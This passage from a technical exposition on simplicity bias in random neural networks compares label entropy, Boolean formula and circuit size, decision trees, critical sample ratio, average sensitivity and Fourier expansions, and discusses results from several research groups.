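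Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, worked out which design choices cause the imbalance between classes. Their theory covers wide networks with one output per class, no bias terms and random data centred at zero. With one hidden layer of linear units, each network splits a large dataset almost exactly in half. With ReLU units, the share of each class varies widely from network to network, though an even split is still the most common. Adding max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of units, makes most networks put nearly all the data in one class.

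The imbalance depends on the average output of a hidden unit over the data, and does not arise if that average is zero. Units with an antisymmetric activation such as tanh have a zero average on centred data, while ReLU units do not, because their outputs are never negative. Shifting the ReLU function by a suitable constant removes the imbalance, and data that are not centred can create it even when the activation would not. Depth amplifies an existing imbalance but cannot create one. A preference for low entropy therefore results from specific design choices and is not a property of all neural networks.

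A preference for low label entropy does not always help. On a dataset with two equally common classes, a network that assigns 90% of the examples to one class can classify at most 60% correctly, so training has to undo the imbalance first. In experiments by Francazi and colleagues, this took longer when the initial imbalance was stronger.

### What the count misses

The table 0101…, a random shuffle of it and the parity table all have an entropy of 1. For this reason, Valle Pérez and colleagues call entropy a "fundamental, though weak" measure. They found that functions with low entropy also have low LZ complexity, but functions with high entropy may have low or high LZ complexity.

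To test for a preference for patterns, one can hold t fixed and see whether probability still varies with complexity.

Mingard and colleagues sampled the weights of a seven-input perceptron with no bias term from a Gaussian 10^8 times. Among functions with the same number t of inputs labelled 1, those with lower LZ complexity tended to be more probable. This was clearest at t = 64, where both very regular and quite complex truth tables are possible. The seven most frequent functions with t = 64 each copy a single input bit, and they were more probable than the most frequent functions with t = 47, a value that rules out such regular tables.

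With the −1/1 coding, every function the perceptron can express is balanced, so label counts cannot explain any variation in probability. Probability still varied from function to function, and it still fell as LZ complexity rose.

Unlike P(t), this second preference depends on the shape of the weight distribution. Multiplying all the weights by a constant has no effect, since the signs of the sums stay the same, but replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones weakens the preference. The function that copies the last bit shows by how much. The perceptron computes it when the last weight is positive, all the others are negative, and the last is larger than the sizes of the others combined. For weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of this is exactly

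P(f) = 2^(−n) / n!.

With five inputs, this probability is 1/3,840, about three times the average for balanced functions. With Gaussian weights, sampling gave a probability about ten times the average. The rank plots for the two weight distributions are nearly identical, which may mean that label entropy largely determines the overall spread of P(f) in a perceptron.

There is only a conjecture, and no comparable theorem, to explain the preference within a fixed t. Each function corresponds to a region of weight space bounded by inequalities, such as "the fourth weight is larger than the first two combined". Mingard and colleagues suggest that complex functions need more of these inequalities and so have smaller regions. They show that the number of inequalities involving three or more weights varies greatly between functions, but do not prove that functions with more of them have lower probability.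 The experiments also cover only functions that a perceptron can express, which excludes parity and nearly all balanced tables.

### Entropy as a control

Label entropy has practical advantages over LZ complexity. It does not depend on the order of the inputs, and a sample of inputs is enough to estimate it. It is also simple enough to prove exact theorems about it for random networks.

Label entropy also serves as a control for richer measures. If a measure correlates with P(f) across all functions, the correlation may come entirely from label counts, so the measure should also predict P(f) among functions with the same t. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the same control to trained networks by fixing the entropy of the target function at 1. For random networks that can express all 2^128 functions, there are so many balanced functions that, if entropy alone determined their probabilities,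 10^10 draws would practically never include the same one twice. Any balanced function that does recur must have some other property that makes it more likely.

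## Formula, circuit and decision-tree size

Label counts cannot explain why some balanced functions are more probable than others, but the number of logical operations a function needs may. Copying one input bit takes no operations, while a typical balanced function takes many. This count also avoids a weakness of LZ complexity, which can change when the input bits are renumbered. However, the count depends on which operations are allowed and how they can be combined, and for some functions this choice determines whether they look simple or complex.

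### Circuits, formulas and trees

A circuit is made of gates that each combine input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and its size is the number of gates. AND, OR and NOT gates can build every Boolean function. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds at most one later gate, so a part that is needed twice must appear twice. In their work on label entropy, Mingard and colleagues measure a function by the number of binary connectives (such as AND and OR) in its shortest formula, so NOT is not counted. Counting NOT as well, or measuring the formula's depth, tends to give similar values, and they treat these definitions as largely interchangeable.

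Two restricted kinds of formula matter for the experiments, and both are built from literals, which are input bits or their negations. A disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins literals with AND into terms, then joins the terms with OR. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) states the standard result that every function with at least one output of 1 has a DNF. A conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins literals with OR into clauses, then joins the clauses with AND. The size of either form can mean its number of terms or clauses, or its total number of connectives.

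A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and each value of that bit leads either to another bit or to a leaf with the final label. Its size is the number of leaves.

The function of four bits that returns 1 when at least three of them are 1 has these sizes:

| Form | Construction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DNF | One term for each set of three bits (4 terms) | 11 connectives |
| CNF | One clause for each pair of bits (6 clauses) | 11 connectives |
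| Unrestricted formula | (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄)) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂)) | 7 connectives |
| Decision tree | Read bits until the label is certain | 10 leaves |

Four of the ten leaves are labelled 1 and six are labelled 0, which matches the four terms and six clauses. In any decision tree, each path to a 1 gives a term for a DNF and each path to a 0 gives a clause for a CNF. A function with a small decision tree therefore has both a short DNF and a short CNF.

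### Most functions need large circuits

In 1949 Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that almost all Boolean functions need circuits of exponential size. Suppose someone builds a circuit gate by gate and takes the last gate as the output. At some point m values are available, namely the n input bits and the outputs of the gates so far. The next gate can apply AND or OR to two different values, which gives m(m − 1) options, or negate one value, which gives m more. That makes m² options in total, so the number of circuits with s gates is at most

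n² × (n + 1)² × … × (n + s − 1)².

This product is smaller than (n + s)^(2s), while there are 2^(2^n) functions of n input bits. Circuits with s = 2^n / (2n) gates can therefore compute only a fraction of the functions, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. Almost all functions need more than 2^n / (2n) gates, which is more than 26,000 gates for 20 input bits.

With seven input bits, there are at most 2.4 × 10^36 circuits with 16 gates, which is less than 1% of the 3.4 × 10^38 possible functions. So more than 99% of functions need at least 17 gates.

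The same count connects circuit size to Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing one of m² options takes 2 log₂ m bits, so a small circuit is a short description of its function. But a function with no small circuit can also have a short description. A short program can go through all truth tables of a given length, test every circuit with up to 2^n / (2n) gates, and print the first table that none of them produces. The program would take extremely long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Like LZ complexity, circuit size can therefore make a regular function look random.

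### What the experiments compute

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, minimal circuit size can be computed, by testing all circuits with one gate, then all circuits with two, and so on until one computes the function. But the number of circuits grows too quickly for this search to be practical, and nobody knows an efficient method for the general problem. If Zipf's law holds, about 1.1 million functions appear at least twice in 10^8 draws from the 7-bit network, and each would need its own search.

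Valle Pérez and colleagues instead looked for a small DNF (sum of products) and counted its operations. They used the Quine–McCluskey method, which starts with one full-length term for every input labelled 1. If two terms differ only in whether one variable is negated, they merge into a shorter term without that variable, because (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y) equals x. When no more terms can merge, the method selects terms that together cover every input labelled 1.

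For the "at least three" function, the starting terms correspond to 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 and 1111. Each of the first four merges with the last, which leaves four terms of three literals, and the function needs all four. Merging is fast for seven bits because each bit is plain, negated or absent, which gives only 3^7 = 2,187 possible terms. Finding the smallest set of terms that covers all the starting terms is harder. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the result the smallest Boolean expression in their main text, but only a small sum of products in their appendix. Even the smallest DNF can be longer than the shortest formula. The "at least three" function needs 11 connectives as a DNF, but 7 are enough in an unrestricted formula.

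They plotted probability against expression size for 10^8 random draws of the standard network, again leaving out functions that appeared only once. As in the LZ plot, the most probable functions had small expressions. This agreement is somewhat informative because LZ detects repeated strings in a table with a fixed order, while Quine–McCluskey finds inputs that differ in one bit and share the label 1.

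The agreement could still come partly from label counts, because functions with few ones have low values on both measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues controlled for entropy only for LZ complexity and a measure of sensitivity, so they did not separate a preference for short expressions from a preference for low entropy.

The size of the shortest sum of products (DNF) also depends on which label is called 1. The function (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₅ ∨ x₆) has a CNF with 5 connectives, but its shortest DNF has eight terms and 23 connectives. Its negation has a DNF with only 5. If the distribution of a random network's final-layer weights and bias is symmetric around zero, the network computes the two functions equally often, because flipping all those signs swaps the labels. The gap between 5 and 23 is therefore unrelated to the network, and taking the smaller of the DNF and CNF sizes would remove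 it.

Decision-tree size does not have this problem, because swapping the labels leaves the tree's shape unchanged. It is also easy to compute exactly for seven bits. Fixing the values of some bits leaves a smaller function, and there are 2,187 ways to do this. The smallest tree for each one comes from trying every remaining bit as the first to read and adding the sizes of the two subtrees, which takes about 5,000 additions in all. Even so, Valle Pérez and colleagues did not include tree size among their five measures, and the studies of random networks by Mingard and colleagues rely on LZ complexity, label entropy and DNF length. These studies therefore leave open how the probability of a function varies with the size of its smallest tree. (The depth of the shallowest tree and the Fourier degree bound each other polynomially, so results about degree are indirectly relevant.)

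### Parity and the choice of operations

The measured complexity of seven-bit parity depends heavily on the permitted form. Flipping any bit changes the label, so no two inputs labelled 1 differ in only one bit, and Quine–McCluskey cannot merge any terms. The DNF therefore needs all 64 terms, with seven literals each. A decision tree must read all seven bits on every path, because the last unread bit always determines the label.

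| Permitted form | Size for 7-bit parity |
|---|---|
| DNF or CNF | 447 connectives |
| Decision tree | 128 leaves |
| Formula with AND, OR and free negation | at most 51 connectives |
| Circuit with AND, OR and NOT gates | at most 24 gates |
| Circuit that may also use XOR (exclusive-or) gates | 6 gates |

No function of seven bits needs more DNF terms than parity. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives the general limit of 2^(n−1) terms for n bits, because the inputs form 2^(n−1) pairs that differ only in the last bit, and one term is enough for each pair. If XOR gates are available, however, parity is among the simplest functions that use all seven bits, since it needs only six two-input gates, the minimum for any such function. By the same counting argument as before, fewer than 1% of all seven-bit functions have a circuit with 15 or fewer gates, even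 if XOR gates are allowed.

Much of this difference comes from limiting the number of layers. Four AND, OR and NOT gates can replace an XOR gate, so removing XOR can make a circuit at most four times as large. This resembles the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, except that the theorem bounds the change by an added constant rather than a constant factor. Converting a circuit to a DNF has no such limit. For parity with n bits, the circuit grows in proportion to n, while the number of terms in the DNF doubles with every extra bit.

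The Boolean inner product takes two groups of n bits and returns 1 if an odd number of positions have a 1 in both groups. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* compares two kinds of network that can compute it. For n = 7, its formulas give 130,065 weights for a network modelled on the function's DNF and 169 for a deeper one. The larger network learned the function better in training experiments, so a function that a small network can compute exactly is not necessarily easy to learn.

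### Few ones guarantee a short formula

Label entropy puts a limit on formula size, which Mingard and colleagues derive by writing out the truth table. Suppose a function labels t inputs 1. A DNF with one full-length term for each of these inputs has t terms, with n − 1 ANDs in each and t − 1 ORs between them, so it has nt − 1 connectives in total. If the zeros are fewer, a CNF with one clause for each zero is shorter. For every function that is not constant, the number of connectives in the shortest formula, K_Bool, therefore satisfies

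K_Bool(f) ≤ n × min(t, 2^n − t) − 1.

Combined with the flat distribution P(t), this limit gives a lower bound on how often a perceptron without a bias term computes a function with a short formula. With seven inputs, the probability that t is 0, 1, 2, 126 or 127 is 5/128, so at least 3.9% of random perceptrons compute a function that needs at most 13 connectives. There are only about 7 × 10^25 formulas of that size, so fewer than one in a trillion of all 7-bit functions are this simple. Mingard and colleagues prove more generally that the probability that the perceptron's function needs k or more connectives is less than 1 − k / (n × 2^n).

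For balanced functions the limit is of little use. At t = 64 it allows 447 connectives, both for parity and for the function that copies a single bit and needs none. A different construction always does better than 447. Any function f can be written as

f = (x ∧ g) ∨ (¬x ∧ h),

where x is one input bit and g and h are functions of the others. Splitting g and h in the same way, and continuing until one bit is left, gives a formula with at most 3 × (2^(n−1) − 1) connectives. For seven bits that is 189, whatever the value of t. Mingard and colleagues use the same kind of split to tighten their limit, but their recursion adds only two connectives per split, although the formula above has three.

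The limit based on t is therefore informative only if a function has at most 27 ones or at most 27 zeros. Of randomly drawn 7-bit perceptrons, 57% have between 28 and 100 ones, and in that range the theorem about P(t) cannot show whether the network is biased toward shorter formulas.

### Random formulas

Simplicity bias also appears in random Boolean formulas, without a neural network. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, uses a construction that Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2004. It starts with a random binary tree with m internal nodes, where every shape is equally likely. Each internal node is labeled AND or OR with equal probability, and each of the m + 1 leaves gets one of the 2n literals at random. The resulting distribution over Boolean functions is not uniform. Berchenko argues that this is the source of simplicity bias, because a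 process that builds functions from randomly chosen parts can produce some functions in many more ways than others.

For large trees, Berchenko quotes a lower bound on the probability of a function f whose smallest tree has L internal nodes:

P(f) ≥ ¼ × (1 / 8n)^L.

This bound cannot be exactly right. A single literal has L = 0, so each of the 2n literals would have a probability of at least 1/4, and the total would exceed 1. A somewhat larger exponent would remove the contradiction without affecting the main argument, which is that each additional connective reduces the guaranteed probability by a factor of 8n (56 for seven bits). Because this is a lower bound, every function with a short formula has a guaranteed minimum probability. The coding-theorem argument for neural networks gives an upper bound, which limits how probable a complex function can be but allows simple functions to be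 rare.

Berchenko uses this to show that a very crude learner can generalize. The learner keeps building random trees until one agrees with all s training examples. It would find the target function itself after about 4 × (8n)^L attempts on average, or fewer. A function that agrees with the target on at most a fraction q of all inputs fits s random examples with a probability of at most q^s. The chance that the learner stops at such a poor function is therefore at most about 4 × (8n)^L × q^s, which is small when

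L < s × ln(1/q) / ln(8n).

Berchenko's example has a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, and he estimates that the target can have on the order of 350,000 gates. That figure uses a base-10 logarithm and omits the factor that depends on the desired accuracy. For an accuracy above 90%, the limit from the inequality is about 12,000 gates. That is still a large formula, but the learner would need an astronomical number of attempts to find it. The example shows that biased sampling can be enough for generalization, even without gradient descent.

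Which functions count as simple depends on the operations the process uses to build them. Trees of AND and OR favour functions with short AND/OR formulas, and the bound gives almost no guarantee for parity. If XOR nodes were also allowed, parity would need only six of them. A ReLU network builds functions from weighted sums and thresholds, and Berchenko's theorem does not identify a corresponding set of logical operations for it.

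### Networks that correspond to DNFs

*Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that perceptrons can implement any logical gate, and that gates can implement any formula. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) make this connection exact in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* for two-layer networks with discrete weights, which correspond one-to-one to DNF formulas.

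A network with one hidden layer can represent a DNF formula by using one hidden unit for each term. The unit's weight on an input bit is +1 if the bit appears plain in the term, −1 if it appears negated and 0 if it is absent. With a suitable threshold, the unit switches on exactly when the term is true, and the output unit computes the OR of the hidden units. The number of non-zero weights in the first layer equals the number of literals in the formula.

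In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) defines K_DNF as the length of a function's shortest DNF and relates it to the smallest weight norm (the overall size of the weights) with which the discrete networks he studies can compute the function. He shows that P(f) exponentially favours functions with low K_DNF. He also finds that these networks can learn functions with low K_DNF but not those with high K_DNF, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, strengthens the preference for short DNFs.

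The construction with weights of −1, 0 and +1 suggests why the prior has this bias. Suppose each weight is drawn independently and uniformly from these three values. The network can compute a function only if every hidden unit is safe, meaning that it never switches on for an input that should get the label 0. If the function copies the first bit, a unit is safe whenever its term contains that bit unnegated, which has probability 1/3. For 7-bit parity, only the 64 full-length terms out of 2,187 are safe, or about 3%. Each additional hidden unit therefore makes the condition about eleven times harder to meet for parity, relative to the copying function.

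Mingard's result is a rare case where the complexity measure comes from the network's structure, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. A network whose hidden units are AND terms will favour functions with few, short terms, just as random AND/OR trees favour short AND/OR formulas. A ReLU network with continuous weights and several layers need not follow the same measure.

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, provide some evidence from convex networks trained with gradient methods on DNFs in which each variable appears at most once. Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, but training converged to compact solutions whose hidden units lined up with the terms of the target formula. That preference may come from gradient descent as much as from the prior, since Bronstein and colleagues observed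 it in trained networks and not in random ones.

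## Critical sample ratio and other measures of sensitivity to input changes

Lempel-Ziv complexity, label entropy and formula size all describe a function's truth table. The truth table of a network that classifies photographs is too large to write out, but we can still test the network with sensitivity measures, which count how often small changes to an input change the label. If the label changes often, the function has many boundaries between labels, and specifying where they all are usually takes a lot of information.

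### Critical samples among real-valued inputs

In 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio (CSR) in a study of how networks memorize data. The measure needs a classifier, a set of m inputs and a radius r. An input x is critical if some point within r of x gets a different label, and

CSR = (number of critical inputs) / m.

"Within r" means that no coordinate changes by more than r, so the permitted points fill a box around x. For an image, each pixel can get brighter or darker by up to r.

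CSR never falls as r grows. It is 0 at r = 0, and for any function with more than one label it reaches 1 once the box covers the whole input space. A CSR value therefore means little without its radius and the scale of the inputs. A radius of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a barely visible change if they run from 0 to 255. The shape of the neighbourhood also affects CSR. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the corners of the box are at a Euclidean distance of √784 r = 28r from its centre, and a Euclidean ball of radius r leaves out most of the box.

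Experimenters can't check every point in a 784-dimensional box, so they have to search it. A common method starts at x and uses the gradient to find the pixel changes that most reduce the network's score for its current label relative to other labels. The search takes a small step in that direction, resets any pixel value outside the box to the nearest edge, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches the step limit. Adding random noise to the steps can help when the gradient gives no useful direction.

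A successful search proves that x is critical, but a failed search does not prove that it isn't. The computed CSR is therefore a lower bound on the true CSR, and its value depends on the size and number of search steps. A comparison between two networks is fair only if the search works about equally well on both.

### Three measures for Boolean functions

For Boolean inputs the smallest possible change is one flipped bit. The number of positions in which two inputs differ is called their Hamming distance. Valle Pérez and colleagues define CSR for Boolean functions as the fraction of all inputs that have a differently labelled neighbour at Hamming distance 1:

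CSR(f) = (1 / 2^n) × (number of inputs x with f(y) ≠ f(x) for at least one y at distance 1).

This version needs neither a radius nor a search. With seven bits there are only 448 pairs of neighbours to compare.

Average sensitivity counts all the flips that change the label, where CSR only registers whether there is one:

s(f) = (1 / 2^n) × Σ_x (number of y at distance 1 from x with f(y) ≠ f(x)).

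For a Boolean function of n bits, the average sensitivity s ranges from 0 to n and equals a weighted sum of the function's squared Fourier coefficients. Each critical input has between 1 and n single-bit flips that change the output, so CSR ≤ s ≤ n × CSR.

Leonardo Franco and Martin Anthony introduced a third measure, generalization complexity, in 2004 to capture how hard a function is to learn. It adds up terms for increasing distances, and each term is the fraction of pairs at that distance with different labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the first two terms, C(f) = C₁(f) + C₂(f), with

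C₁(f) = 1 / (2^n × n) × Σ_x Σ_{y at distance 1} |f(x) − f(y)|,

C₂(f) = 2 / (2^n × n(n − 1)) × Σ_x Σ_{y at distance 2} |f(x) − f(y)|.

C₁ is simply the average sensitivity divided by n. Applying the definitions to functions of seven bits gives these values:

| Function of seven bits | CSR | Average sensitivity | C₁ | C₂ | C₁ + C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if all seven bits are 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
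| Majority: 1 if at least four bits are 1 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1 if two particular bits agree | 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Parity | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all functions | 0.99 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the majority function on seven bits, an input is critical only if it contains three or four ones. There are 35 inputs of each kind, so the CSR is 70/128. Each of these 70 inputs has four bits whose flip changes the label, so the average sensitivity is 280/128, or about 2.19.

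### Why copying a bit looks complex

The table shows the main weakness of Boolean CSR, which is that one of the simplest functions gets the highest possible complexity. When a function copies one input bit, flipping that bit always changes the label, so every input is critical. CSR is then 1, the same as for parity and slightly more than the average of 127/128 over all functions.

Every function of the form x₁ XOR g, where g is any function of the other six bits, has a CSR of 1. There are 2^64 choices of g, from constant functions to tables with no pattern. A high CSR is therefore almost no evidence of how complex a function is. Low values are more informative, because few functions have them.

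Average sensitivity separates copying (1), majority (2.19) and parity (7). For a function that labels exactly half of the inputs 1, the lowest possible value is 1, and only functions that copy a bit or its negation reach it. Generalization complexity is also lower for copying than for majority, but it does not distinguish parity from a typical random function. Flipping two bits never changes the parity label, so C₂ is 0 and the total is 1, exactly the average over all functions. Parity on only five of the seven bits has a higher total, 1.19, than parity on all seven.

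All three measures avoid some problems of LZ complexity and DNF size, because reordering the truth table, renumbering the input bits or swapping the two labels does not change them. Like the earlier measures, they are confounded by label balance, since low label entropy forces low sensitivity. When n = 7, a function with t ones has at most 8t critical inputs (the ones and their neighbours), so a function with eight ones has a CSR of at most 0.5 wherever the ones are.

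Low average sensitivity is evidence that a function has a short description. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998 that a Boolean function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on only a few input bits, and the truth table of a function of k bits has only 2^k entries. A short description does not imply low sensitivity, since parity can be computed by a very short program but has maximal sensitivity.

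In samples of 10^8 draws from the standard 7-bit network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability fell as its CSR or generalization complexity rose, much as it did with LZ complexity. Because CSR is a weak measure of complexity, some exceptions to this trend would not count against simplicity bias. For instance, the perceptron's most frequent balanced functions all have a CSR of 1, even though they only copy a single input bit.

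### A theorem about wide random networks

In 2019 De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that the functions of wide random ReLU networks have low sensitivity. Their networks take strings of n bits, coded −1 and 1, and have independent Gaussian weights and biases. The sign of the output decides the label. The results hold for any fixed number of hidden layers when n is large:

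| Average for a given input | Wide random ReLU network | Function picked uniformly at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to the nearest differently labelled input | at least √(n / (2π ln n)) | 1 |
| Random flips until the label changes | proportional to n; about n/3 in simulations | 2 |

For the lower row, the procedure flips randomly chosen bits one at a time, never the same bit twice, until the label changes. The count is the number of flips, or n if the label never changes. De Palma and colleagues proved that the average count is at least t₀ × n, where t₀ is a positive constant that does not depend on n.

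With 1,000 input bits, the nearest input with a different label is about 5 flips away, while changing the label by flipping random bits takes about 330 flips. With 10,000 bits, the numbers are about 13 and 3,300. Well-chosen flips are therefore far more effective than random ones, and the share of bits they need to change shrinks as the number of input bits grows. De Palma and colleagues connect this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them.

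### How the proof works

The proof replaces the network with a Gaussian process. Each unit in a wide layer sums many independent random contributions, so by the central limit theorem the result is close to Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and only their correlations matter. For two n-bit inputs that differ in h bits, the correlation of the outputs is F(1 − 2h/n). F depends on the architecture and on the variances of the weights and biases, and F(1) = 1.

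For ReLU networks, the slope of F at 1, written F′(1), is greater than 0 and at most 1. When h is small compared with n, the correlation is therefore about

1 − 2F′(1)h/n.

Flipping a few of an input's thousands of bits usually barely changes the output, so the label changes only if the output was already close to zero or the flips have an unusually large effect.

A rough calculation gives the distance to the nearest different label. Measure outputs in standard deviations, and suppose that the output for x is z > 0. For an input y at distance h, the output then has a mean close to z and a variance of about 4F′(1)h/n. It is negative with a probability of roughly

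exp(−z²n / (8F′(1)h)).

There are roughly exp(h ln(n/h)) inputs at distance h. When h is small, the probability is so tiny that the expected number of differently labelled inputs is close to zero. As h grows, the number of inputs rises and the probability becomes less tiny. The two exponents balance at

h* = z / (2√F′(1)) × √(n / ln n),

because ln(n/h) is about half of ln n at this distance. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π). Putting this in for z gives an average distance of √(n / (2πF′(1) ln n)), and F′(1) ≤ 1 turns that into the bound in the table.

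Below h*, the expected number of differently labelled inputs is near zero, so there is almost certainly none. Above h*, the expected number becomes very large. This does not guarantee that most networks have such an input, but simulations support the formula. De Palma and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks for each value of n, with two hidden layers of n units and no bias terms. They searched for the nearest input with a different label by repeatedly flipping the bit that moved the output furthest towards zero, and they checked this method against an exhaustive search on smaller networks. From about n = 100, the distance followed the predicted curve, with a coefficient of 0.405 on √(n / ln n), compared with the theoretical value of 1/√(2π), or 0.399.

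The result for random flips has a simpler, heuristic explanation. One flip changes the output by a random amount with variance 4F′(1)/n. If successive changes were independent, their total variance would reach 1, the variance of the output, after n / (4F′(1)) flips, which is at least n/4. The measured value was about 0.33n.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem distinguishes random networks from random functions, but not deep networks from shallow ones. The simulated networks have F′(1) = 1. A perceptron with Gaussian weights and no bias term has F(t) = t, so its F′(1) is also 1. The formula therefore predicts the same distance for both, which means that this kind of low sensitivity does not require hidden layers.

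Nor does the theorem apply to the seven-bit system. For n = 7 the formula gives 0.76 flips, less than the smallest possible distance of 1. However, the Gaussian limit still yields the average sensitivity for small n. Two outputs with correlation ρ have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the mean of s(f) over wide random networks is

n × arccos(F(1 − 2/n)) / π.

With seven inputs coded −1 and 1 and no bias terms, this gives an average sensitivity of 1.73 for a perceptron, 1.57 for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and 1.45 for a network with two. The average over all Boolean functions is 3.5. Label balance cannot explain the perceptron's low value, because a perceptron with this coding and no bias term always labels exactly half of the inputs 1. Limited expressivity can explain part of the difference, because no function that a seven-input perceptron can compute has a higher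 average sensitivity than the majority function.

For other activation functions, both distances still grow with n in the same way, but they can be much shorter. In a tanh network with large weights, F′(1) can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the distance to the nearest different label is inversely proportional to the square root of F′(1). If every layer multiplied F′(1) by 1.5, ten layers would raise it to about 58. The predicted distance for 1,000 input bits would then fall from 4.8 flips to 0.6, which is uninformative because any change to the input flips at least one bit.

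De Palma and colleagues use "simple" in their title to mean insensitive to input changes, which is a narrower property than having a short description. Parity has a short description, but they conclude that a random network computes it with a probability exponentially small in n. Their theorem therefore describes a bias against sensitive functions, including some that are simple by other measures.

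### Measuring the prior on images

CSR is most useful when there is no truth table to compress. Suppose a random network labels 1,000 images. The labels can be written as a string, but the images have no natural order like the numerical order of Boolean inputs. Specifying one of the 1,000! possible orders takes about 8,500 bits, while the labels themselves take only 1,000 bits for two classes or about 3,300 for ten. The LZ complexity of the string would mostly reflect the arbitrary choice of order. CSR can be computed without an order because it uses distances between inputs, and unlike label entropy, it depends on where the labels change.

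Valle Pérez and colleagues used the critical sample ratio (CSR) to look for simplicity bias in a four-layer convolutional network. They drew 250 random weight settings and recorded how each resulting network assigned one of two labels to each of the same 1,000 random CIFAR10 images. Because there are 2^1000 possible labelings, far too many to estimate P(f) by counting repeats, they treated the network as a Gaussian process and calculated the probability that 1,000 jointly Gaussian outputs have exactly the observed signs. This probability fell as CSR rose, and they describe the correlation as remarkably good.

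The probabilities rely on two approximations. The first treats a finite-width network as a Gaussian process, which is exact only in the limit of infinite width. On sets of 10 MNIST images, where counting is feasible, the frequencies from a fully connected network agreed closely with those from the Gaussian process. The second is needed because the probability of a particular set of signs has no simple formula. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared two standard approximations on sets of 1,000 inputs and found that the log probabilities differed by less than about 10%. The probabilities themselves could still differ by many orders of magnitude, so the overall trend is more trustworthy than any single point.

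The Gaussian process assigns a probability to every labelling, even those too rare to estimate by counting repeats, so the 250 points represent typical draws from the prior.

But label balance may account for much of the correlation. A labeling in which one class dominates tends to be more probable than a balanced one, and a network that produces it probably has fewer decision boundaries near the images. Ruling this out would require comparing labelings with the same label counts.

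The plotted probability concerns only the labels of the 1,000 images, while CSR depends on the labels of altered images around them, so two networks can agree on all 1,000 images and still have different CSRs.

Mingard and colleagues used CSR to measure the prior over complexity, P(K), in their study of ordered and chaotic networks. They drew 20,000 random weight settings for fully connected tanh networks with ten layers of 200 units and calculated CSR on 1,000 MNIST images. Raising the standard deviation σ_w from 1 to 2 made high CSR values far more probable. In theory, adding layers in the chaotic regime, where each layer increases F′(1), should have a similar effect, but they did not vary depth in this measurement.

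The shift is consistent with their results for Boolean functions, but it is weaker as independent evidence. In the chaotic regime, by definition, similar inputs drift apart, and CSR measures almost the same thing. A rise in CSR therefore confirms that the network has become chaotic, but does not show whether its functions have also become harder to describe. Mingard and colleagues noted in 2023 that they knew of no comparison between complexity measures on image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR10.

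A function on images can have a low CSR and still be very complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues make a related argument about Gaussian kernels, a family of models that favour functions with similar outputs for nearby inputs. Suppose a function is constant within regions of width λ but otherwise unrestricted. In d dimensions there are about (1/λ)^d such regions, so there are about 2^((1/λ)^d) ways to label them. With λ = 1/2 and the 784 dimensions of MNIST, that is 2^(2^784) functions, the same as the number of Boolean functions of 784 bits. Local smoothness alone is therefore a weak form of simplicity when inputs have many dimensions.

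The shape of P(K) also has to be interpreted differently when K is CSR, because the number of functions with a given K does not grow as 2^K. For example, almost all of the 2^128 seven-bit Boolean functions have a CSR close to 1. A plot of P(K) by CSR can show that one random network produces more sensitive functions than another, but it cannot show whether the bias is strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions.

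## Fourier degree and Fourier weight

Average sensitivity gives each Boolean function a single number, such as 1 for copying a bit and 7 for parity on seven bits. The Fourier expansion splits that number into parts by expressing the function as a weighted sum of parities. Parities of more input bits add more to the sensitivity for the same weight. For very wide random networks, theory gives the expected size of each part without sampling.

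### A function as a sum of parities

Write each input bit and each label as −1 instead of 0 and as +1 instead of 1. For a set S of input bits, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. For the empty set it is always 1. With n input bits there are 2^n such products, and every Boolean function is a sum of them in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), where f̂(S) is the average of f(x) χ_S(x) over all inputs.

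The coefficient f̂(S) is 1 if f equals the parity, −1 if f is always its opposite, and 0 if the two agree on exactly half of the inputs.

AND on two bits has the label +1 only when both bits are +1. Its average label is −1/2, which is the coefficient of the empty set. It agrees with x₁ on three of the four inputs and disagrees on one, so the coefficient of x₁ is (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. The same count holds for x₂ and for the product x₁x₂. Hence

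AND(x₁, x₂) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

Exclusive-or has only one term, −x₁x₂.

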